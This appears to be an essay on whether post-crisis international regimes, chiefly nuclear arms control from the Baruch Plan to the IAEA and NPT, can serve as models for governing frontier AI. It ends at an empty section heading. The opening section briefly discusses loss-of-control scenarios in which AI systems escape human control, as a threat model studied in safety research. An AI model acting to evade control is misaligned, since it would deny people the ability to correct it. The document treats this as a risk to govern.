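# Post-Crisis International Regimes as Models for Governing Frontier AI, and the Order of Safety, Stability and Development

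## Frontier AI, international regimes and what must come first

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Since 2023, researchers, company founders and officials have proposed governing these systems through international institutions. Many of them take as their model the nuclear arms control treaties of the Cold War and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. States created or strengthened several of these nuclear institutions after a war, an accident or a near-disaster. The proposals for AI differ in design and in what should come first. Some authors want AI made safe before anything else. Others think that rival states must first stop threatening one another, and still others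 that countries should develop the technology together under shared control.

Much of the concern is about superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, but AI capabilities are rising fast. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability, often 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the time horizon on largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

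One of the two dangers the proposals address is loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with advisers from over 30 countries, uses the term for scenarios in which nobody controls one or more AI systems and regaining control would be either enormously costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the difference between a recovery that is "extremely costly" and one that is "impossible". The difference also matters to anyone who expects a crisis to bring governments together, because governments could still found an institution to prevent another incident after a very costly one, but might be unable to if people could not regain control. How likely these scenarios are remains in dispute. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from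 Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds them only weakly plausible on present evidence, but concludes that this is enough to justify continued monitoring as models act with more autonomy.

The other danger is a race between states. Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a government that restrains its own AI companies may lose its lead to a foreign programme, and that the rival government has the same fear. Each may then press on even if both would be better off slowing down together, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Racing plausibly makes loss of control more likely, since safety work takes time and a government that fears defeat has little to spare. Still, a remedy for one danger may leave the other in place. A country that won the race could build a system it could not control, and two countries with perfectly controllable AI could go to war over whose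 was stronger.

### Compute and the comparison with uranium

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. They measure it in chips or in operations, usually floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. During training, a developer uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers until the model acquires its abilities. Inference is the later stage, when the finished model does work for its users.

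Frontier training takes enormous amounts of compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling about every six months. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up most of the difference by buying more chips. They had good reason to, because researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's errors fall predictably as its size, data and training compute increase. By early 2024 an AI supercomputer contained tens of thousands of specialised chips and could draw as much power as tens of thousands of American households. Even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders.

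This dependence on scarce hardware is what makes the comparison with nuclear material possible. Knowledge alone does not give a state a nuclear weapon. It also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is physical, hard to make and possible to weigh. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* attributes four comparable properties to AI chips:

- Detectability: large data centres need conspicuous buildings, cooling and power supplies.
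- Excludability: whoever holds the chips can keep other people from using them.
- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and add up their rated performance.
- Supply chain concentration: a small number of firms dominate the key steps of production, and a single manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

Algorithms and trained models are much harder to govern in this way, because anyone who obtains a copy can make another at almost no cost.

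A government that can measure compute can set a compute threshold, an amount above which it restricts, monitors or bans a training run or a cluster of chips. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required American companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had used that much compute at the beginning of 2024.

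The analogy with uranium is weak in several places. Most AI compute goes to inference for ordinary customers, so an inspector who finds a data centre must still determine whether a forbidden training run is under way there. A government might hide chips underground or within another industrial site, though in early 2024 nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. Developers might also learn to spread training over many smaller sites. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, so a limit that covers every dangerous system today may miss some of them later. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and the designer's skill, and does not shrink every year. Finally, a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, and counting the chips that produced it does not help once that has happened.

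### Regimes and the shocks behind them

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the standard definition of an international regime: "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge" in one area of world politics. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct, and norms are general rights and obligations. Rules require or forbid particular acts, and procedures are the ways of reaching collective decisions. An AI regime might rest on the principle that uncontrolled superintelligence endangers every country and the norm that no country should build it. It would also need a rule, such as a compute threshold, and a procedure for lowering the threshold as algorithms improve.

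Krasner separates regimes from one-off agreements. A regime makes further agreements easier, and its members accept some short-term losses because they expect others to reciprocate later. Susan Strange, writing in the same collection, objected that such arrangements are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or national interests change. Robert Jervis, another contributor, noted that few regimes exist in security, where one state's gain often looks like another's loss. Both objections apply with some force to AI, since the governments that would have to accept limits on it also regard it as a source of national power.

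International issues are often governed by a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no authority over one another. Climate policy, for example, has a framework convention, a scientific panel, funds and coalitions of cities. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts the same for AI, and says the search for one all-purpose institution faded within a year of the first calls for an "IAEA for superintelligence". A regime complex allows progress on one problem while talks on another are stuck. It also allows a dissatisfied government to move to a friendlier forum or set up its own. The nuclear order is a regime complex too, in which the IAEA works alongside multilateral treaties, bargains between the largest nuclear powers and clubs of exporting states. Anyone who proposes an IAEA for AI therefore has to explain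 what would perform the functions of the other parts.

Those parts serve different purposes. Gan adopts Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's definition of arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. It limits what rivals build or use and does not require them to trust each other. Nonproliferation means preventing a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or groups. The American export controls of October 2022, which stopped sales of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations, resemble nonproliferation in their method, but the United States imposed them without China's agreement. Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised, through inspections, satellites or records of where chips go.

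A post-crisis regime is one that states created or strengthened in response to a war, an accident, a near-disaster or a discovered violation. The phrase covers three rather different histories.

States sometimes create international regimes after a crisis. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and by September states had adopted a convention that requires them to notify one another of nuclear accidents with cross-border effects.

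After a crisis, states sometimes repair an existing regime. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA and its members kept the purpose of inspection but widened the inspectors' powers. Krasner would class this as change within a regime, because the rules and procedures changed but the principles and norms did not.

In other cases a regime grows slowly and people later credit it to a shock. The idea for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, came before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, though the crisis may have added urgency. Ireland had raised the idea at the United Nations in 1958, and the General Assembly called for such an agreement in 1961.

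The distinction matters for whether governments should wait for a crisis before building a regime for AI, as the saying that crises create regimes can seem to suggest. Governments can only repair an institution they have already built, and slow growth depends on years of diplomacy before the shock. Only the cases of founding give much support to waiting, and then only if the shock leaves governments able to act.

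### Three meanings of "must come first"

Sequencing means deciding which steps must come first because later ones depend on them. Washington and Moscow disagreed about sequencing in the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. A Narrow Path, a plan for AI published in 2024, uses sequencing to order its three phases. In the AI debate, the goals that might come first are safety, meaning that no one builds AI that people cannot control; stability between rivals; and controlled development, meaning that more capable AI is built only under agreed limits, inspection or joint management.

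A claim that A must come before B may mean that B is impossible without A. For instance, no agency can enforce a compute threshold without some way of estimating compute. Such claims are strong and easy to test, since a single case of B without A refutes them.

More often the claim is that B is politically unattainable without A. Nothing physical prevents two governments from halting AI development by informal agreement, but it is hard to imagine either accepting one. The evidence for this kind of claim is what governments have accepted in the past and what they say they would accept now. It can go out of date quickly, because an election or a disaster may change what is attainable.

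Or the claim may be that B is dangerous without A. People who want safety to precede superintelligence usually mean this. They worry because building superintelligence first may be entirely possible, and because governments may allow it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons without any system of inspection. The Soviet Union joined, then ran a very large secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades. Verification was therefore a precondition for a safe ban, but not for reaching agreement on a ban. Plans for AI need the same distinction. Showing that developing superintelligence before making it safe would be catastrophic gives governments a reason to wait, but does not show that they will.

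### Two meanings of stability

The word "stability" causes a similar difficulty. Institutional stability means that an agreement survives rivalry, cheating and withdrawal. Strategic stability means that no rival gains by racing ahead or striking first. Writers confuse the two, understandably, because each tends to support the other. But two nuclear powers can have a degree of strategic stability without any agreement if they deter each other with arsenals that no treaty limits. An agreement can also keep its members, budget and inspectors for some time while new technology gives one party a growing reason to break it. "Stability before development" may therefore require a durable treaty organisation, or only a balance in which no rival gains by suddenly racing ahead.

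Gan models how the loss of strategic stability could bring down an agreement. Two countries pause their most advanced AI work, with one six months behind the other. At first the follower draws 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, but this source disappears as the gap closes. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would therefore need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused, which gives the leader time to notice and respond. But both countries keep acquiring compute during the pause, so by month 24 catching up in secret would take only 5.74 months.

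Shorter warning times require more monitoring, which is expensive. In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to at least one side after month 18.9, even though the terms of the agreement and the gap between the countries have not changed. This date follows from assumed payoffs and growth rates, and Gan offers it as an illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the limit to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The mechanism is more persuasive than the dates, but it depends on compute continuing to grow, which suggests that a pause would last longer if it also limited new chips.

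Some preconditions depend on each other. States will not stop developing AI unless they can verify that their rivals have stopped too, because a state that stops alone is vulnerable. Yet verification is hard to build while they race. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the need for substantial political will among the barriers, and rivals in a race have little of it. The access that reassures one side may also expose the other's secrets, and Gan cites an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare for this reason.

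Both halves of the circle are claims about what is politically attainable, not about what is possible, so they leave room for partial steps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a government that made verification a priority could have minimal mechanisms in months and more robust ones in a few years. It adds that effective methods could themselves help to bring agreements about. Rivals might start with a crude check on a modest limit and use the experience to negotiate a better check on a stricter one. The slow pace is a problem because, at the rate that Kinniment and colleagues measured, AI time horizons would double ten times during three years of such work.

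## 1945 to 1949: plans to put atomic energy under international control

Scientists proposed international control of atomic energy before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. Bohr urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on "international control", meaning rules or an organisation to govern atomic weapons and the science and materials behind them. He did not explain how inspection would work or what would happen to existing bombs. Roosevelt mainly came away suspecting that Bohr might be a security risk. In September 1944 two senior American science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing scientific information under international inspection. Few other officials considered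 the matter, because the government kept the bomb secret from nearly all of them.

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how ideas like Bohr's became official American policy within a year. Many people now expected the next major war to destroy cities and kill millions, and the war they had just lived through made them feel that ordinary politics had failed. Governments were already founding new institutions such as the United Nations, so another seemed less strange than it would have in 1938. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, formed organisations to lobby for international control, and newspapers and officials listened to them. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy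 Commission, and the General Assembly created it the next month.

The idea of international control was therefore more than a year old when Hiroshima was bombed. The bombing made the weapon public and gave politicians a reason to discuss a proposal that would have sounded naive before. The end of the war also did much to make them willing to discuss it, and it is hard to say how much the bomb alone would have influenced them.

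### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare a position for the new commission. The committee gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. They produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

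The consultants, like most people, began with the idea of a ban on atomic weapons that inspectors would police. After some weeks they concluded unanimously that this could not provide security. Atomic power and atomic bombs require much of the same work, from mining uranium to producing bomb material. If nations could lawfully run plants that produced this material, inspectors would have to find out what the owners intended to do with it.

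Inspection on that scale seemed unworkable to the consultants. A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of the country's scientists. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that good scientists would take the job, since it offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Above all, each government would know that its rival's peaceful plants could soon make bombs, and this fear would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

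Barnard and colleagues proposed to take the dangerous work away from nations altogether. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would:

- own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and mine and refine them;
- build and run the reactors and separation plants that could produce bomb material;
- carry out research on atomic explosives, so that no government would know more about them than the Authority did;
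- license safer activities, such as research reactors and the production of radioactive isotopes, to nations and private firms.

Under this arrangement, any uranium mine or separation plant that did not belong to the Authority would be a violation, so inspectors would no longer need to prove the owner's intent. The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural material able to sustain a chain reaction. If atomic energy could be made from clay or iron, the consultants wrote, the problem would be vastly more difficult.

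The Acheson-Lilienthal plan also depended on "denaturing" nuclear fuel, which never became an effective safeguard. The Authority would supply national power stations with fuel to which it had added another isotope of the same element, so that the fuel could run a reactor but not readily explode. The consultants admitted that a government with enough skill and equipment could undo this. Scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, criticised the idea soon after publication. By 9 April 1946, the public questions were serious enough for Groves to convene a group of Manhattan Project scientists on the subject, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

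The consultants thought any United Nations guard would be little more than a token against the army of the country where a plant stood, so they did not expect the Authority to defend its plants. They proposed instead to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations so that no country had a marked advantage. If a government seized the plants on its soil, that would be a clear sign of warlike intent, and other governments could take over the plants on theirs. They would all then start building bombs from roughly the same position. The plan would not make atomic war impossible, but no country could prepare for it without alerting the others.

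In planning the transition to international control, Barnard and colleagues separated the steps that had to come first for the system to work from those whose timing would affect only whether governments accepted it. Many later plans lack this distinction. The Authority had to survey and control raw materials before it could do much else. The consultants left the second kind of step to negotiation, including when the United States would stop making bombs and hand over its plants. Acheson's committee added that the plan did not commit the United States to a date for ending bomb production.

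The United States would also share its knowledge with the Authority in stages, starting with theory and ending with how to build the bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the theory revealed during the opening talks might save a well-equipped country as much as one year of a five-year effort to build a bomb.

### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and altered it before addressing the United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the main changes.

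Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Soviet officials valued the veto, which let each of the five permanent members block a decision, because they thought the United States and its friends dominated the United Nations. The transition would begin with a survey of raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union, and the United States would give up its bombs only after control was working. Baruch also left much mining and refining to private industry, which the Authority would license or inspect. This change has had less attention than the veto, but it weakened the original reasoning. Once private firms could lawfully mine uranium, a mine would no longer be a warning sign, and inspectors would again have to work out where the ore was going.

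Baruch's stand on the veto gained the United States very little. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries would have to decide whether to go to war, and a United Nations vote would not settle that. But Baruch had presented his stand to the American public as essential and could not easily give it up.

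The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a different plan. States would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Violations would be a "crime against humanity", but each government would set the penalties in its own law. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would see that states kept the agreement. Both would answer to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply. The plan resembled the ban that the American consultants had examined and rejected three months earlier, but provided for even less inspection.

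### The dispute over order

The United States wanted to begin with a treaty and a survey of raw materials, then put mines and plants under the Authority, and give up its bombs last. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the details of control afterwards. The risks that Zaidi and Dafoe describe show why neither government would accept the other's sequence. Under the American sequence, those risks were distributed roughly as follows.

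| Step | What the United States risked | What the Soviet Union risked |
|---|---|---|
| Talks at the United Nations | Revealing information that could speed up the Soviet programme, and losing some of the diplomatic value of the bomb | Comparatively little, and its delegates might learn something useful |
| Survey of raw materials and facilities | Little, since it kept its bombs and plants | Showing American planners what to attack, and opening a closed society to foreigners |
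| Transfer of mines and plants to the Authority | Losing its lead in production methods | Depending on an agency it expected Americans to run, while only the United States had bombs |
| Surrender of the bombs | Facing a larger Soviet army in Europe without them, and perhaps a hidden Soviet programme | Finding that Washington never took this step |

Wallace explained to Truman why Baruch's plan was difficult for the Soviet Union, which held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking to see both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could abandon the process after the survey having given up almost nothing.

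The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had the same imbalance in a milder form. Spreading plants among nations would protect a country only once the Authority had built some there. Until then the existing plants would be in the United States, and the consultants reassured American readers that a breakdown during the transition would leave their country in a favourable position. Soviet readers could conclude that a breakdown would leave their own country at a disadvantage, because the protection the plan offered them would come last.

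Gromyko's sequence would have put the risk on the United States, which had sent most of its soldiers home and counted on the bomb to deter an invasion of Western Europe. It would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, with no reliable way to learn whether a Soviet programme continued in secret.

Some American officials had proposed a less rigid order in 1945. Bush drew up a plan in November with three stages: scientific exchange, then inspection, and finally the conversion of American bombs to peaceful uses. A State Department version in December allowed a later stage to begin before an earlier one was complete. Overlapping stages could have shortened the time when only one side was exposed, but could not have eliminated it, because only one country had bombs. They also had little support at home. Byrnes left key passages on stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow in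 December, and Truman made him put them back.

### From the vote to the Soviet bomb

The talks continued through the autumn of 1946 while relations worsened. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, arrived in New York sounding conciliatory, then attacked the plan and Baruch personally before the General Assembly. In December ten members of the commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, its abstention amounted to a veto. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was asking Baruch's successor to withdraw from the negotiations.

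Neither country had slowed its bomb programme during the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Groves had usually said it would take twenty years, while Bush and Conant's 1944 estimate was much closer. The United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons, compared with fewer than 20 in 1947.

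### Why the plans failed

The dispute over the order of steps is an obvious candidate, but it was probably not the decisive cause of the Baruch Plan's failure. In its first detailed attack on the plan, the Soviet press asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the transition. But what historians know about Stalin suggests that a fairer order would have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, did not much fear an arms race and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

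Some officials in Washington were insincere as well. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a compromise, because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. By the middle of 1946 both the administration and Moscow were negotiating for propaganda, and Moscow also hoped to learn about the American programme. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes Oppenheimer's judgement that the Baruch Plan was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Oppenheimer and the other consultants, however, appear to have sincerely believed that their own plan could work.

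Some of the cynicism came from mistrust that had grown for other reasons. The American and Soviet governments were quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. In February and March 1946, the discovery of a Soviet spy ring alarmed the American public just as the consultants were finishing their work. Truman seems to have been genuinely interested in international control early that year, but lost interest after deciding that concessions would not change Soviet policy.

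Secrecy made matters worse. It delayed serious planning until after Hiroshima. Groves's confidence about the Soviet timetable rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so other officials had little chance to question his estimate. Much of the American public believed in a single "atomic secret" that the Soviet Union must not learn, though the basic science was already public and spies had passed on much of the rest. According to Summerscales, Oppenheimer complained that American politicians advocated openness while guarding their own nuclear secrets. Henry Stimson, secretary of war until September 1945, had argued that hiding facts of nature would only encourage the Soviet Union to develop a bomb in secret. He may have been right, but Stalin already had a strong enough motive to build one.

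Domestic politics explains the form of the American offer better than its outcome. It led to Baruch's appointment as negotiator and exhausted the scientists, who spent more of 1946 fighting for civilian control of atomic energy at home than studying the plans for international control.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have saved the plan. They think better policymaking would have made little difference. Success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 and a more accommodating successor, far less conflict over Europe and Asia, or two powers of equal strength. This is persuasive, though they note that historians have written much less about the Soviet side. It also means that the problem of order was never fairly tested, because no two governments that both wanted an agreement tried to find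 a sequence each could accept. Such governments would still have faced the imbalance between a country with bombs and a country without, so sincerity might not have been enough.

### What AI writers took from the episode

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote with AI in mind, and their findings are mostly about how a new technology affects politics. Radical schemes can win wide support, including from officials who care only about national power, but this support is weak and can vanish within months. Technical experts can shape policy if they are politically skilled. Secrecy is likely to damage both deliberation and trust. They note that Stimson called for a pact with Moscow just before retiring, and suggest that officials about to leave office may be willing to back idealistic policies. They also found support for force. Several American generals wanted to use it to prevent a Soviet bomb, and even the philosopher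 Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. In one of them, Toby Ord uses Soviet espionage to argue that safety research cannot wait until just before powerful AI arrives, because stolen ideas would keep rivals close behind and leave little time for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, but acknowledge that states would have to give up a great deal of sovereignty.

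According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. They infer that other nations cannot be expected to see an AI plan as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. A treaty that froze AI development today would face the same objection, since it would preserve whatever lead one country held when it took effect.

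A small campaign has adopted the name of the 1946 plan. The Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*, published in July 2024, called for non-governmental organisations, and later states, to create a federal intergovernmental organisation for AI. Guerreschi, the coalition's president, says in *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* that it wants to avoid the failures of 1946 by making treaties in a more effective and inclusive way. The coalition has since turned towards a treaty led by the United States and China. Guerreschi describes a plan to reach about a dozen people who might persuade President Trump, and notes that Trump was born on the day of Baruch's speech. The coalition reports that it held a roundtable in Washington in September 2026, then moved to private consultations, and has working channels to four of twelve "power brokers".

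The name is a slightly odd choice, because Baruch's version added the terms Moscow most disliked to the American offer. An organisation with broad authority over dangerous AI, on terms that rivals had helped to write, would be closer in spirit to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The emphasis on Trump is also awkward, because an American president did propose international control in 1946 and Stalin did not consent. A treaty that Washington and Beijing drafted together would at least avoid the mistake of letting one side set the terms, but the coalition would then need access to Chinese leaders as much as to Trump's circle.

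### How much one failure can show

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is to some extent a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the result. They advise readers to study how decision-makers formed beliefs and reacted to events, and to put less weight on the outcome. Their caution seems right, and it affects some lessons more than others.

The United States offered, on paper, to give up the most powerful weapon in the world while it was the only country that had it. This one case is enough to show that states can discuss such a step. It also illustrates a practical problem, which is that a survey of resources can expose one party before the other. But a single case cannot show that this problem always prevents agreement, or that a plan without it would have succeeded.

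The differences between AI and the bomb limit the lessons further. A comparison in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that AI had not yet caused mass deaths, so there had been no Hiroshima to frighten governments. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead the development of AI, and that its accident risks are harder to picture than a ruined city. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old weapon changes its position in the world, whereas the strategic value of AI rises continuously. This difference matters for sequencing. In 1946 everyone knew what the final step would be, even if they disagreed about its date, but two countries negotiating over AI would have trouble agreeing on what the leader must surrender, or on when it had done so.

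*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares several technologies and finds that a governance structure like the nuclear one may suit AI if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Frontier AI meets these conditions as long as training it requires enormous numbers of chips. That dependence may weaken as algorithms improve, which would make AI harder to monitor. The consultants of 1946 were relieved not to face a similar problem, since atomic energy did not depend on materials as common as clay and iron.

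Boudreaux and colleagues draw a plausible conclusion about a leader's advantage, but the Baruch Plan alone is weak evidence for it, because Stalin would probably have refused a fairer plan too. Most countries also later accepted an unequal agreement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognised five states as nuclear powers and asked every other member to renounce the bomb. By then the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and the treaty favoured both of them. Unequal terms may therefore be acceptable to countries outside a race but not to the runner-up, which has the most to lose if the race stops.

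## 1953 onwards: the nuclear institutions built after later crises

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments gave up trying to place all dangerous nuclear work under a single authority. They instead built narrower institutions: an agency that inspects civilian nuclear material, a group of exporting countries, conventions on accidents, and a series of treaties between Washington and Moscow. Most of these came between five months and twelve years after a shock.

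### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested atomic bombs, and many other countries wanted reactors. On 8 December, in a speech to the United Nations usually called Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers hand over weapons-grade uranium and other materials to a new international agency. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993), the agency could share them with other nations for peaceful purposes such as agriculture.

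Eisenhower hoped the agency would improve farming, but its chief purpose, as Fischer recounts in *Looking back*, was to reverse the arms race. It would reduce American and Soviet stocks of bomb material until neither country had enough for a surprise knock-out blow, and would later monitor a freeze on new production. Fischer counts four main tasks in the proposal and judges that, when the IAEA began work in 1957, none was likely to be achieved soon.

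The agency's statute required it to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to make sure that nobody used its help for military purposes. It could start promoting nuclear technology at once, but it had very little to inspect because its safeguards covered only projects that it assisted or that governments chose to submit. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the agency uses to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. It issued its first safeguards rules in 1961.

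*Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) traces the first public proposal for safeguards to November 1945, when the American, British and Canadian leaders said they would share basic atomic science only once acceptable safeguards existed. In 1953 the United States reversed this order, offering to share materials and know-how before any international inspectorate was at work, because the Soviet bomb had ended the monopoly that secrecy was meant to protect.

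Some of the motives for Atoms for Peace were less lofty. Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* describes it as partly an attempt to legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks and to draw public attention away from its military side. Eisenhower was also claiming leadership in a field where other governments had their own ideas about what the rules should be.

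*Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) considers what AI policy can learn from the IAEA, which both promotes and controls nuclear technology. Promotion probably helped to get the agency started, because few countries would have joined a body that offered them only inspections. But promotion also spread knowledge and equipment that are useful for making bombs. Law and Ho cite the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes later.

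### The hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the two countries were close to nuclear war. Official messages between them typically took six hours to deliver, according to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*, and Washington needed nearly twelve to receive and decode Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's first settlement offer. A second, tougher message arrived before the Americans had drafted a reply.

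On 20 June 1963, eight months after the crisis, the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the hotline. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* calls the timing "no coincidence". But the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* dates the preliminary discussions to 1954, when the Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack. By early 1962 both governments had submitted draft disarmament treaties with provisions on accidental war. PNND, a network of legislators who work on disarmament, describes the crisis as the "final, compelling impetus". The two governments improved the link in 1971 and expanded it in 1984.

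The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a complete ban since 1958, but could not agree on inspections. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven visits a year to suspicious sites, while Khrushchev would accept two or three. Once the negotiators left underground tests out, each country could watch for violations with its own instruments, and they finished the text in less than two weeks.

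Both agreements started with measures that needed the least trust, since the hotline limited no weapons and the test ban required no inspectors. The ban still allowed underground tests, so both countries moved their testing underground and went on developing new warheads. A treaty against all nuclear tests did not open for signature until 1996 and has never entered into force. Radioactive fallout had been the public's main complaint, and once it was gone there was much less pressure to ban the remaining tests.

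### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the suppliers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. Its five recognised nuclear powers are the states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

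These obligations are lopsided because countries without the bomb must act first. They renounce it on joining and accept inspections, while the nuclear powers have no deadline for disarming and nobody inspects their progress. Most governments accepted this because they had no bomb to surrender, did not want their neighbours to get one, and in many cases had a nuclear-armed ally. But India, Israel and Pakistan, which were among the countries most likely to want a bomb, never joined.

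India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. India called the explosion itself peaceful. This was roughly the danger of sharing nuclear technology first and inspecting later. Seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the group sent the IAEA common guidelines and a list of materials and equipment that members should export only under safeguards.

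Here too, some of the work began before the test. A committee of NPT members under Claude Zangger of Switzerland had started drawing up a similar list in 1971. But France had not joined the NPT, so a separate group that could include it was useful, and the test gave suppliers a reason to go further than the treaty required. Neither group belongs to the IAEA. The suppliers also did not need their customers' consent, which made agreement quicker but left many developing countries resentful.

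### How safeguards work

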